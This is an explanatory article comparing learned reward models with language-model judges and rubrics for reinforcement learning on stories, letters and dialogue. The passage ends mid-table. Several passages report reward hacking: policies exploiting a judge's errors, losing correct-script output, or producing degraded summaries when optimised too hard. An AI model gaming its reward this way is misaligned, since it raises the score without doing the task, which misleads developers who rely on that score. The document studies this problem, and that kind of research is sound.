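# Training language models for writing and dialogue with a judge's verdicts instead of a learned reward model

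## How a model is trained when there is no right answer

A large language model first learns to predict the next word of existing text. Its developers then train it to answer questions, follow instructions and hold a conversation, and much of this later training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can work out the reward by checking the answer. Stories, letters, advice and conversation have no single right answer to check against, so developers long relied on a second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, to set the reward. Since 2025 many of them have turned to a language model that reads the answers and judges them, often against a written list of criteria.

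A large share of the tasks people give language models have no answer key. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 56.4% for open-ended requests such as creative writing, advice, brainstorming and explanation.

### Four drafts of one story

A prompt might ask for a story of about 300 words in which a lighthouse keeper works the last night before the light becomes automatic. The model writes four answers. In A, the keeper fills in the log as usual, and the final entry is a joke that only the previous keeper would have understood. B is a brisk story about a storm, a fishing boat and a rescue, and it is much like other storm stories. C is quiet and well made until its last paragraph, which explains what the lighthouse symbolized. D stops halfway through and offers three possible titles instead of an ending.

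Almost any reader would rank D last. Many would rank A first, though some would prefer the storm, and B and C could go in either order. Training needs more than this loose agreement. It needs a numerical score for each draft, and it needs scores for a great many drafts. A person could score these four stories, but in one run that the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Those questions were problems whose answers a program could mark. No staff of editors could read five million stories fast enough to keep up with training, so most of the signal for stories also has to come from something automatic.

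### From four rewards to one update

The model being trained is the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action. Here the actions are words. A *draft* (usually called a "rollout" in papers) is one complete answer that the policy writes during training, and a *group* is all the drafts it writes for the same prompt.

In each round of training, the policy writes a group of drafts, choosing words with some randomness so that the drafts differ. A reward source gives each draft a score. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each draft's score to get the draft's *advantage*. It then changes the policy's weights slightly, making drafts with a positive advantage more probable and drafts with a negative one less probable. The updated policy writes new drafts for the next round.

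A widely used recipe for this loop is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation, needs an additional model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how well a draft ought to do. GRPO drops that model and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. For draft i in a group of G drafts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage is

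A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Suppose the four lighthouse stories receive 9, 7, 7 and 1 out of 10. The mean is 6. The squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 25, which average 9, so the standard deviation is 3.

| Draft | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
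| A (the log entry) | 9 | +3 | +1.00 |
| B (the storm) | 7 | +1 | +0.33 |
| C (the explained ending) | 7 | +1 | +0.33 |
| D (unfinished) | 1 | −5 | −1.67 |

In this group, training pushes the model hardest away from D and next hardest towards A. It also pushes the model mildly towards B and C, mostly because D's low score pulls down the mean. If D had been a competent story worth 8, the mean would have been 7.75 and both B and C would have scored below it.

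A draft's advantage applies to every token (a word or a piece of one) in it, so C's good opening and the sermon at its end both receive +0.33. The policy can learn to leave out the sermon only over many groups in which some drafts have it and others do not. A judge may well have identified that fault in its written analysis, but standard reinforcement learning uses only the final score and discards the rest. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) aims to make use of the discarded analysis.

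Under this formula, the advantages depend only on differences between rewards within a group. Adding two points to every reward also raises the mean by two, so the advantages don't change. A judge that scores every draft too high by the same amount therefore doesn't affect training, but one that favors storms or long drafts does. If all four drafts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, however much the stories differ.

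Dividing by the standard deviation can be a problem when the rewards come from a judge. Suppose the scores had been 7.3, 7.1, 7.1 and 6.5. Their mean is 7.0 and their standard deviation 0.3, so the advantages are the same as in the table, although the judge rated the four drafts nearly equal. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, that the division gives extra weight to prompts on which the rewards hardly vary. He sees some merit in this for mathematics, because a group in which one answer out of many is right may be a hard problem worth learning from. With stories, a small spread may be only noise in the scoring, and the division makes it count as much as a large difference. Some developers, such as Motwani and colleagues, only subtract the mean, which would give the four near-equal stories advantages of +0.3, +0.1, +0.1 and −0.5.

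GRPO also slows changes to the policy in two ways. It limits how much the policy gains from changing the probability of a draft in a single round of updates, and it adds a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from a reference copy, usually an earlier version of itself. Neither method corrects a reward that favors the wrong drafts.

### What an exact check can settle

The formula works with rewards from any source. In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek took them from a trained reward model, even for mathematics. By *DeepSeek-R1*, the company had switched to rules for reasoning problems. The policy had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known solution, and code was run against a set of test cases. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these problems because it had observed *reward hacking* in large-scale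 training, where the reward goes up without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. If the solution is 42, a rule-based check gives no reward for an answer of 41, however confident the text around it is.

This works because correctness in such tasks does not depend on who judges it. *RLLM* (Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues) calls tasks *verifiable* when they have objective criteria of correctness, and *non-verifiable* when they are inherently subjective and no outside reference can settle what is correct. It divides verifiable tasks into those that a simple rule can mark and those where it takes some reasoning to see that two expressions are the same. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a spectrum, with mathematics and coding at one end, questions with loosely structured answers in the middle, and creative writing and dialogue at the other end.

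The lighthouse story passes only part of the test. A program can count the words, confirm that the text is in English and look for a lighthouse. Those checks would catch a draft of 2,000 words, but A, B and C might all satisfy them equally, and a policy rewarded only by these checks would learn to write 300 English words with a lighthouse in them. Storing a reference story does not help much either. One stored solution is enough for an equation because every correct solution arrives at the same value, but two good stories about the keeper may have nothing else in common. A reward for resembling the stored story would penalize draft A for its joke.

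The same difficulty is sharper in conversation. A man might write that his dog died this morning and that he feels foolish for having cried at work. A good reply might be two sentences long, or might ask the dog's name. Its quality depends on its effect on this particular man, who is not there during training to report it. A correct final value can serve as a proxy for a correct solution to a maths problem, but no property of the reply's text can serve as a proxy for its effect on him. Quality also has several aspects. *LLM-as-a-Coach* lists factuality, relevance, completeness, organisation and style for open-ended tasks in general. These can conflict, and adding a paragraph on the stages of grief would make the reply more complete but probably worse.

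So the reward has to come from an automatic judgement. *DeepSeek-R1* mentions writing in its limitations as a task for which dependable reward models are hard to build.

### How free is "reward-model-free"?

Many newer systems do without a reward model in the traditional sense, and the possible arrangements can be roughly ordered by how much of it they remove.

A *learned reward model* is a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers so that the answer people preferred gets the higher score. They usually do this with the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. The trained reward model reads a draft and returns a score, such as 3.7, without giving reasons.

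A *judge* can replace the reward model that outputs a single number. It is a language model that reads drafts and writes a verdict in ordinary text, from which the training program extracts the reward. A judge that developers have trained on preference data is called a *generative reward model*. Its reward takes a different form but may still come from the same data. *RRC* (2026), for example, trained both single-number and generative reward models on the same 40,500 labelled preferences. Such training does not guarantee close agreement with people. The story judge in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) reached 68% alignment with human judgements after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

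In the third approach, a developer takes an existing model as the judge, freezes its weights, and prompts it with the drafts and perhaps a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. The judge is often larger and stronger than the policy. This adds no new preference data, but human taste still influences the verdicts through whoever wrote the rubric and through the judge's earlier training. Whitehouse and colleagues warn that a prompted judge's verdicts often become unreliable when the policy's drafts move away from the kind of text the judge handles well, or when the judge is not sufficiently better than the policy.

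The approach with the least outside supervision also removes the separate judge, so the policy judges its own drafts. Motwani and colleagues use a frozen copy of the policy from before training as the judge, with no new human annotation and no stronger model to learn from. They argue that a model can recognize a better story than it would write because judging is easier than writing. A writer has to search an enormous space of possible stories, while a judge only has to rank a few.

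An initial experiment tested whether a model can judge stories better than it writes them, which the training method relies on. A model wrote N stories to a prompt, compared every pair and selected the story with the most wins. If the model's judgement were worthless, the selected story would be no better on average than a single attempt. With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, as referee, the selected stories beat single attempts more than half the time from N = 2 upwards. The margin grew with N, and it was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. Models of this size therefore seem to judge better than they write, at least for short fiction. However, the referee was also a language model, so the test shows that the small models' choices agree with those of a stronger model, but not that they agree with readers' choices.

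The frozen copy's verdicts still reflect whatever preferences the starting policy acquired in earlier training. That policy had already been through instruction tuning, the stage in which developers teach a model to respond helpfully, and Whitehouse and colleagues note that the instruction-tuned models of this family (Alibaba's Qwen) have also undergone reinforcement learning.

The ladder ranks systems by two things at once, the kind of machine that produces the reward and the source of the preferences that machine learned from. Real systems often stand on a different rung for each. In Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the policy judges its own drafts, but its developers first used a mixture of public and in-house preference datasets to teach it to judge, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). Jia and colleagues contrast their text-writing judge with the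 single-number kind, yet they trained it on about 10,000 pairs of writing samples that they had selected from a larger preference collection with the help of a single-number reward model. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek stopped using single-number reward models for hard-to-verify tasks and made the policy its own judge, but it kept "a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

Whether a system uses a learned reward model does not determine whether it relies on human judgments. For helpfulness, *DeepSeek-R1* used a conventional learned reward model that outputs a single number, but that reward model's 66,000 training pairs had no human labels. Instead, an earlier DeepSeek model compared the two answers in each pair four times, with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference. At this stage of training, the company's 2025 model therefore relied on machine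 verdicts through its reward model, while its 2026 model had no reward model but relied partly on people. The judge in *RLLM* also learned from labels that a stronger model supplied.

"Reward-model-free" can accurately describe a system without a separate model that outputs only a numerical score. If the term means that human preferences don't influence the reward at all, probably none of these systems qualifies. When a judge is reported to outperform a learned reward model, it helps to know what data each was trained on, because better data could explain the result as easily as a better type of model.

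*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which avoids a reward model in another sense. It trains the policy directly on a fixed set of preference pairs, so it needs neither fresh drafts nor a judge during training.

### Where the views part

Developers had not settled on one method by late 2026. Some would keep the learned reward model because it scores a draft without writing anything first, which matters when a run produces millions of drafts. When its training pairs come from people, it also learns directly from their choices. Critics reply that a score without an explanation is easy to exploit, and that the reward model judges quality less reliably on answers unlike those in its training data.

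Others would have a judge read each draft alone and give it a *pointwise score*. This requires only one verdict per draft, and a developer who wants different behaviour can rewrite the rubric without collecting new preferences. The weakness is the spacing of the scores. GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group, so if the judge gives 7 to both the storm and the story with the sermon, those scores don't train the policy to favour one over the other.

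A judge can compare drafts two at a time instead of scoring each one. In each *pairwise verdict*, the judge picks the better draft, and a draft's reward is the share of the other drafts in its group that it beats. This can separate two fairly good drafts that would have received the same score. But it requires more judging. Four drafts make six pairs, or twelve verdicts if the judge sees each pair in both orders to offset any preference for the draft it reads first. Sixteen drafts require 240 verdicts this way, compared with sixteen scores. The dispute between scoring and comparing is largely about whether comparisons still give a sharper signal when the judge contradicts itself, and whether that signal is worth the extra computation.

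The sceptics distrust automatic judges of any kind as targets for long training. They argue that the policy learns whatever raises the reward, and that the longer it trains, the more of its remaining gains come from exploiting the judge's mistakes. DeepSeek acted on a version of this view in *DeepSeek-R1*, using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because longer exposure risked reward hacking. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a more drastic case, in which a policy for Indian languages was trained against a judge that wrote out its reasoning about two answers before scoring and ranking them. On tasks that called for output in English, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the policy often copied the text in the original language. On the sceptics' view, a developer may use a judge for a few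 hundred steps, or as one check among several, but should not rely on it alone for long training.

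## The case for a learned reward model

The learned reward model came first, and its defenders can point to an early success on a task with no single correct answer. In 2020 OpenAI trained models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. About 80 contractors picked the better summary from each of many pairs, and OpenAI fitted a reward model to their choices. A policy then wrote a million summaries. It received one reward for each, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that human evaluators preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to those from a 12-billion-parameter model that had only learned to imitate human summaries. They preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the original posters' own 70% of the time, or 65% after OpenAI corrected for length.

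That result is now dated. The models were small, a summary can be checked against its source text, and the comparison was with imitation, not with a machine judge. But the reasoning still holds. People find it hard to say what makes a piece of writing good and fairly easy to say which of two pieces they prefer, so a developer can collect those preferences and train a model to infer from them what makes writing good.

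### From choices to scores

Labellers only choose between texts, so none of them supplies the reward model's score, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, connects their choices to the scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as a's score increases relative to the other response's. The difference, a's score minus the other's, is the natural logarithm of the odds that a reader picks a.

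Suppose three readers in four prefer lighthouse story A, with the log entry, to B, with the storm. The odds are 3 to 1, so their scores should differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. Suppose also that two readers in three prefer B to C, with the explained ending. Those scores should differ by ln 2, or about 0.69. Only differences matter, so we can set C's score to 0, which puts B at 0.69 and A at 1.79. The formula then predicts that A should beat C with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.79)), or about 86%, even though no reader has compared the two.

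In practice most pairs have a single label, and a neural network computes the scores from the text. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected). With A at 1.79 and B at 0.69, the loss is −ln 0.75 = 0.29 if a reader picks A, and training widens the gap a little. If a reader picks B, the loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.39, and training narrows the gap three times as strongly. When three readers pick A for every one who picks B, these adjustments cancel at a gap of exactly 1.10, so the size of the gap reflects how divided the readers are. Because the network scores the text itself, it can also score stories that nobody has labelled.

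### What a single number offers

The main attraction of a learned reward model is that it learns from readers' choices, so it can pick up preferences that a rubric's writer didn't think of. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) looked for traits that separate the winning stories from the losing ones in *LitBench*, a benchmark of story pairs ranked by Reddit votes. Witty dialogue and self-referential storytelling counted in a story's favour, and long passages of world-building counted against it. The largest coefficient they list is a penalty on sustained first-person narration. A developer drafting a rubric would probably include imagery and tension, as one of their own prompts for judges did, but would be unlikely to think of penalising first-person narration. The developer may not want that preference, however, since it may belong to one forum more than to readers at large.

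A second advantage is that a reward model's scores are continuous, so ties like the two 7s for the storm and the explained ending would be rare. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) tested whether differences in score match the preferences of nine professional writers, using a reward model that predicts quality from 1 to 10. When two texts differed by half a point or less, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time. When they differed by more than three points, the figure was 80%. In a separate test, applying a professional's edits to a paragraph one at a time raised the median score by 0.2 with each edit, although the model had never trained on half-edited text. Large gaps are therefore informative, but a policy that learns from very small ones is learning mostly from noise, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can amplify that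 noise.

The most practical argument for a learned reward model is that it needs less computation. It scores a complete draft in one forward pass, or one run through the network, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. A judge that writes 200 tokens of analysis needs about 200 runs, one after another. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) points out that a reasoning judge makes scoring a third heavy use of processors, alongside writing the drafts and updating the policy. However, the reward model saves computation by not writing, so a judge that answers with one letter gets much of the same saving. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that reasoning judges are more accurate and look for a compromise. Their model gives its verdict in the first token when it is confident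 and reasons at length only when it is not, which cut the tokens used by 22.5%.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) adds a statistical argument for giving each draft a single score. Suppose labellers compare every pair among K drafts, n times each. A model that estimates each pair's preference separately has only n labels for each estimate, while a model with one score per draft can use the labels from all K − 1 pairs that include that draft. With the same labels, the theoretical upper limit on the error is larger for the pair-by-pair model by a factor of order √K, or roughly 4 for 16 drafts. Larger errors give the policy more to exploit. The proof concerns worst-case limits, so actual errors could differ less. It also assumes that one score per draft can describe people's preferences.

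That assumption is not quite true. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, ranks each chatbot by a single Bradley-Terry score. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that contests between near-copies of the same chatbot are more decisive than these scores predict. But more flexible models, which allow A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, predicted new votes hardly any better. One number per item therefore seems a reasonable simplification, at least for whole chatbots.

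### How well the number predicts readers

The strongest evidence for this view in fiction comes from LitBench. Its stories are from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories to each other's prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. Fein and colleagues kept stories of at least 50 words and at most 2,048 tokens that had at least ten votes. They then paired stories written to the same prompt if their votes differed by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the later story, because an earlier story has had more time to collect votes. In 65% of the pairs the winner was the longer story, so they dropped pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

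This left 43,827 pairs for training, all from before 2023, and 2,480 newer pairs for testing. The filtering seems to have helped. When Fein and colleagues trained a small reward model on larger but less carefully filtered sets of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs, its accuracy levelled off at 65% to 70%.

They then asked ten language models with no special training to pick the better story in each test pair, showing every pair in both orders. The models agreed with the readers' votes between 58% of the time, for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and 73%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best Bradley-Terry reward model, which also had 8 billion parameters, reached 78%. A generative reward model that answered only "A" or "B" did about as well, but one trained on examples by GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first reached only 72%. All the untrained judges date from mid-2025 or earlier, and a current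 one might well close the five-point gap.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote new stories for 40 of the prompts, 64 stories per prompt. For each prompt, 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain, at least ten to a pair, chose between the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest. They chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time and the lower-scoring one 43.6%. An earlier version, *LitBench* by Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), gives 57% and 41%, and reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same stories. The reward model therefore agrees with human preferences on machine-written fiction, but only weakly. These pairs were the extremes of 64 stories, and drafts in a training group will usually be closer in score.

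A second benchmark looks much worse for the learned reward model. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models write texts in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals, in English and Chinese. They removed texts with factual mistakes, serious grammatical errors or obvious failures to follow the prompt, so that the rest differed mainly in creativity, style and emotional effect. Trained annotators scored the texts from 0 to 3. In each of the benchmark's 1,800 pairs, at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

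On these pairs, four reward models that output a single number averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and fourteen prompted judges averaged 53.9%. Three reward models that reason before choosing averaged about 65% across English and Chinese. The 81.8% reported in the abstract is the English score of the best of these three, which scored 73.3% in Chinese.

Two of the single-number models, one of them a reward model for mathematics, have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Ying and colleagues also emphasize large differences between genres, such as 18.2% for one model on Chinese poetry and 81.8% for another. But two and nine correct answers out of eleven would give those figures, so small samples may explain much of the difference.

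On both benchmarks, the best model trained specifically to judge preferences beats the best general-purpose judge that only has a prompt. The results seem to conflict on whether a model that outputs a single number can judge writing at all, with scores of 78% on one benchmark and 52.7% on the other. Differences in training data explain most of this conflict. Fein and colleagues trained their reward models on tens of thousands of pairs from the same forum as the test, while Ying and colleagues used existing reward models that had never been trained on their data. The 52.7% result mainly shows that a reward model trained for something else, such as mathematics or general helpfulness, is a poor judge of style.

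The two papers' results on reasoning are harder to reconcile. Written reasoning lowered accuracy in LitBench, while the reasoning models scored higher in *Beyond Correctness*. Reasoning alone can't explain the higher scores, because the prompted judges in *Beyond Correctness* that reason at length did no better than the others, and OpenAI's o3 scored only 48.1% in English. How a model learns to reason about writing probably matters more. Fein and colleagues trained their model to imitate another model's explanations, and fluent explanations can accompany a wrong choice.

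*Rewarding Creativity* is the more serious counter-evidence, because it trained its own Bradley-Terry reward models for storytelling. These models agreed with professional screenwriters on only 52% to 54% of 500 pairs, compared with 60% and 62% for two prompted commercial models and 68% for the trained reasoning judge. But according to the appendix, the training preferences came from language models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and human labels were used mainly in the judge's first stage. If so, the test gives little evidence about reward models that learn from people, which are the kind that supporters of this view defend.

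| Study | Single-number reward models | Prompted judges | Trained to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | 78% (best, trained on matching data) | 58–73% | 72% |
| Ying and colleagues | 52.7% (mean, no matching data) | 53.9% (mean) | about 65% (mean) |
| *Rewarding Creativity* | 52–54% (largely machine labels) | 60–62% | 65–68% |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | 74% (best, trained on expert edits) | 41–64% | 67–69% |

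### Paying for labels, and using them elsewhere

Human labels are expensive, and a prompted judge needs none. OpenAI paid its contractors by the hour, trained them and held video calls with them, because labellers in an earlier project had rated mediocre summaries highly and the policy had learned to write them. Expert readers cost more. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid writers $100 for every ten sets of three texts they ranked.

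One reply is to use preferences that people have already expressed, as LitBench did with votes. Another is to learn more from each label. Chakrabarty and colleagues took paragraphs written by language models and edited by professional writers, and treated each edited version as better than the original. A thousand such samples were enough to train a small model that averaged 74% on five sets of writing comparisons, compared with 60.5% for a general-purpose reward model and 64% for o3, the best prompted judge.

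Part of that lead comes from an easy set of pairs in which one text is by a person and the other by a machine. A commercial AI-text detector got every pair right. Without that set, the reward model's simple average falls to 68% and o3's to 63%. This comparison is fairer for training, where a machine writes every draft.

Labels may also fail to transfer to new data. When Fein and colleagues tried their reward model on the same five sets, it scored between 47% and 54% on four of them. It scored 67% on the fifth, where people had written both texts, as they had written the stories it was trained on. The model based on expert edits scored 51% on votes by the general public in Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's policies did transfer from Reddit posts to news articles without further training, and labellers rated their summaries highly. But this does not prove that the reward model used to train them would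 judge news summaries well.

The defenders' best answer is that a developer should collect a modest number of labels on the kind of text the policy will write. A small company could collect a thousand edited paragraphs. But changing the task, for example from short stories to condolence letters, would require another round of labelling, whereas a judge would need only a new prompt.

### Readers who disagree

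Disagreement among readers may explain some of the missing accuracy. If three readers in four prefer A to B, a model that always picks A matches a randomly chosen reader 75% of the time, and no model can do better. The highest accuracy a model can expect on a whole benchmark is the average size of the majority across its pairs. If readers typically split 60 to 40 on the machine-written stories in LitBench, even a perfect reward model would have scored 60%, and 56.4% would be close to the maximum.

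Estimates of how much readers agree vary widely. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that its human annotators agreed with one another 91.6% of the time, and that a machine judge agreed with them 89.9% of the time. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a case where agreement is close to chance and a majority vote depends on who took part. The texts and questions differ, so neither figure can serve as the upper limit on agreement for writing in general. Benchmarks also tend to raise agreement by leaving out close calls, as LitBench did with its 25% rule and *Beyond Correctness* did with its two-out-of-three rule, but groups of drafts in training contain many close calls.

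Agreement rates also depend on how a study measures them. If readers split 75–25, two picked at random agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), but a model that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a randomly picked reader 75% of the time and with the majority vote every time. So a model can agree with the group more often than readers agree with each other, without having better taste than any of them.

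Critics go further and doubt that an average reader is worth modelling. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked chatbots separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was practically zero (0.04) with Bradley-Terry scores, but 0.43 with Elo ratings, another way of turning wins and losses into a ranking. Such a large difference between two methods on the same votes suggests that much of the apparent disagreement is noise from users with few votes, though even a correlation of 0.43 leaves a lot of room for personal taste.

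A single score also hides whether readers are split. Two stories may have equal scores because everyone finds them equally good, or because half the readers love the joke in the log and the other half find it cold. The reward model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) predicts a spread as well as an average, using datasets in which several people labelled each pair. This helps a developer see where readers disagree, but somebody still has to decide which readers count. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. OpenAI recommends hiring labellers from the groups that a model will affect.

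### A policy that moves away from its data

The labels describe drafts written before training, which then changes how the policy writes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why more labels of the same kind do not solve this. If a reward model cannot represent human taste exactly, fitting it to the labels produces the best approximation for the texts in its data. Once the policy writes differently, a different approximation would fit better, and the old one steers training in the wrong direction. Even unlimited labels on the early drafts and unlimited training might not lead to the best policy.

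OpenAI saw this happen in 2020. When it loosened the penalty for drifting and optimized its policies harder for the reward, their summaries eventually got worse. One Reddit user had asked whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics, and a summary of the post began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Researchers measured the decline more systematically in 2022.

The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current drafts and refit the reward model, which requires more labels each time. It also creates a feedback loop, because the policy is trained to raise the reward model's scores and its drafts become the data for training the next reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses this loop as a game. A policy that stops writing quiet endings, for example, also stops producing the pairs from which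 the reward model could learn to score them highly.

Defenders of learned reward models can fairly reply that judges have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that a policy learning from a trained reasoning judge climbed to 803 on the study's reference Elo scale, then fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no such training. When the judges gave only an answer, without reasoning, training them helped throughout, and the policy peaked at 961, against 476 with an untrained judge. Learning from preferences can evidently produce a much better reward than prompting alone, but a developer still has to know when to stop training the policy or collect new human preferences.

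## The case that a judge's score is enough

A learned reward model needs preference labels, its own training run, and new labels once the policy's writing changes. Some developers skip this and use a judge's pointwise score as the reward. They argue that a capable model can already distinguish a good letter from a bad one, and that GRPO needs little else.

### Leaving out the reward model

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model replaces human labellers. It normally compares pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward model to its choices. Before the current generation of judges, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) also tried a variant without the reward model in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They prompted the labelling model to rate each draft from 1 to 10 during training and used the rating as the reward.

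For summaries of Reddit posts, the same small model, PaLM 2 XS, supplied the feedback in both versions, and only the reward differed. The direct version used the judge's score as the reward, while the other used a reward model trained on the judge's feedback. Human evaluators preferred the direct version's summaries to the starting policy's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the version with a reward model. They preferred the direct version to the reward-model version 60% of the time. In helpful dialogue, the direct version beat its starting policy 66% of the time, even though the judge and the starting policy were the same model.

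Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons the direct version won. Fitting a reward model to the judge's choices may lose some of the judge's information, and a reward model trained on early drafts becomes less accurate as the policy changes. The direct version may also have won partly because the reward model was trained on bad comparisons. When comparing pairs, PaLM 2 XS agreed with human preferences only 62.7% of the time, while the largest PaLM 2 model agreed 78.0% of the time. Small models were also more easily swayed by the order of the answers, which can't affect a judge that reads one draft at a time.

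The final version of the experiment appeared in 2024, and its models were weak by current standards. The reward model that lost to the direct version was trained on a machine's labels. A policy trained with a reward model fitted to human labels beat the same starting policy 73% of the time, about as often as the direct version, which won 74% of the time. The result is therefore a good argument against putting a reward model between a judge and a policy, but a much weaker argument against using human labels.

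*POLARIS* (2026), a method for training small models to write long stories, repeats the argument for fiction. It objects that a trained reward model reduces a story's quality to one number, needs its own training pipeline and goes stale. The *POLARIS* judge scores each aspect of the story separately and cites evidence from the text. The objection about staleness is fair, though a prompted judge can also become unreliable on unfamiliar drafts, as Whitehouse and colleagues warn. The objection about the single number is less convincing, because *POLARIS* also combines its scores into one reward before the policy learns from them.

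### A finer scale from the same judge

Judges tend to bunch their scores. Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that a judge with a five-point scale may give mostly 3s. Bunching produces the ties that GRPO can't learn from.

Lee and colleagues had a way round this. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could write. Instead of taking the most probable one, they took the average of all ten, weighted by probability:

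s = Σ x · p(x)

where x runs from 1 to 10 and p(x) is the probability that the judge writes x. This is the *expected score*. Suppose the judge would give 7 to both the storm story, B, and the story with the explained ending, C. For B, the probabilities are 10% for a 6, 60% for a 7 and 30% for an 8. For C, they are 30%, 60% and 10%. The expected scores are

B: 6 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.3 = 7.2

C: 6 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.1 = 6.8

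The tie is gone, and the judge has done no extra work.

The method requires access to the judge's probabilities, which some commercial providers don't offer. It probably also works less well when the judge writes an analysis first, because most of the probability then usually falls on one number. In either case, a developer can instead ask for the score several times and average the results. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, averaged 25 scores from 0 to 100 for each criterion. If the scores vary independently, this cuts the random error to a fifth of that of a single score. But grading their training data this way took 92 hours on a machine with eight processors, compared with 40 hours for five scores per criterion. Using five scores worked nearly as well on two of the three benchmarks they checked, but gave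 less consistent results on the third, which includes harder and vaguer instructions.

A more finely graded score isn't necessarily more accurate. The gap between 7.2 and 6.8 could reflect a judge's slight preference for storms, and Chakrabarty and colleagues found that gaps this small, on a similar scale, were very poor predictors of what an individual writer would prefer.

A judge's scores don't have to be right in absolute terms. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a cheap judge stands in for an expert one while a policy learns to write short stories of about 1,000 words. A language model reads examples graded by both judges and writes a rubric to help the cheap judge match the expert. The model is told that the two judges need to agree only on the advantage, not on the scores themselves.

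### Adding up a rubric

A judge asked only for a score out of 10 has to decide for itself what counts as quality. A rubric takes that decision away from it. In the simplest version the judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the draft meets:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the draft meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria there are.

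Suppose the prompt asks for a short letter of condolence to a colleague whose mother, Elena, has died. A developer might choose these four criteria:

- The letter recalls something specific about Elena (weight 5).
- It doesn't look for a bright side to her death (weight 4).
- It makes one concrete offer of help (weight 2).
- It is under 150 words (weight 1).

The policy writes four letters. Letter 1 only describes how Elena taught the writer to prune roses. Letter 2 is polite and general, and includes an offer to cover Thursday's meeting. Letter 3 includes the memory of the roses and an offer to bring dinner, but adds that at least Elena is no longer in pain. Letter 4 includes the same memory and offer without that remark, and is 240 words long.

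| Letter | Specific memory (5) | No bright side (4) | Offer of help (2) | Under 150 words (1) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
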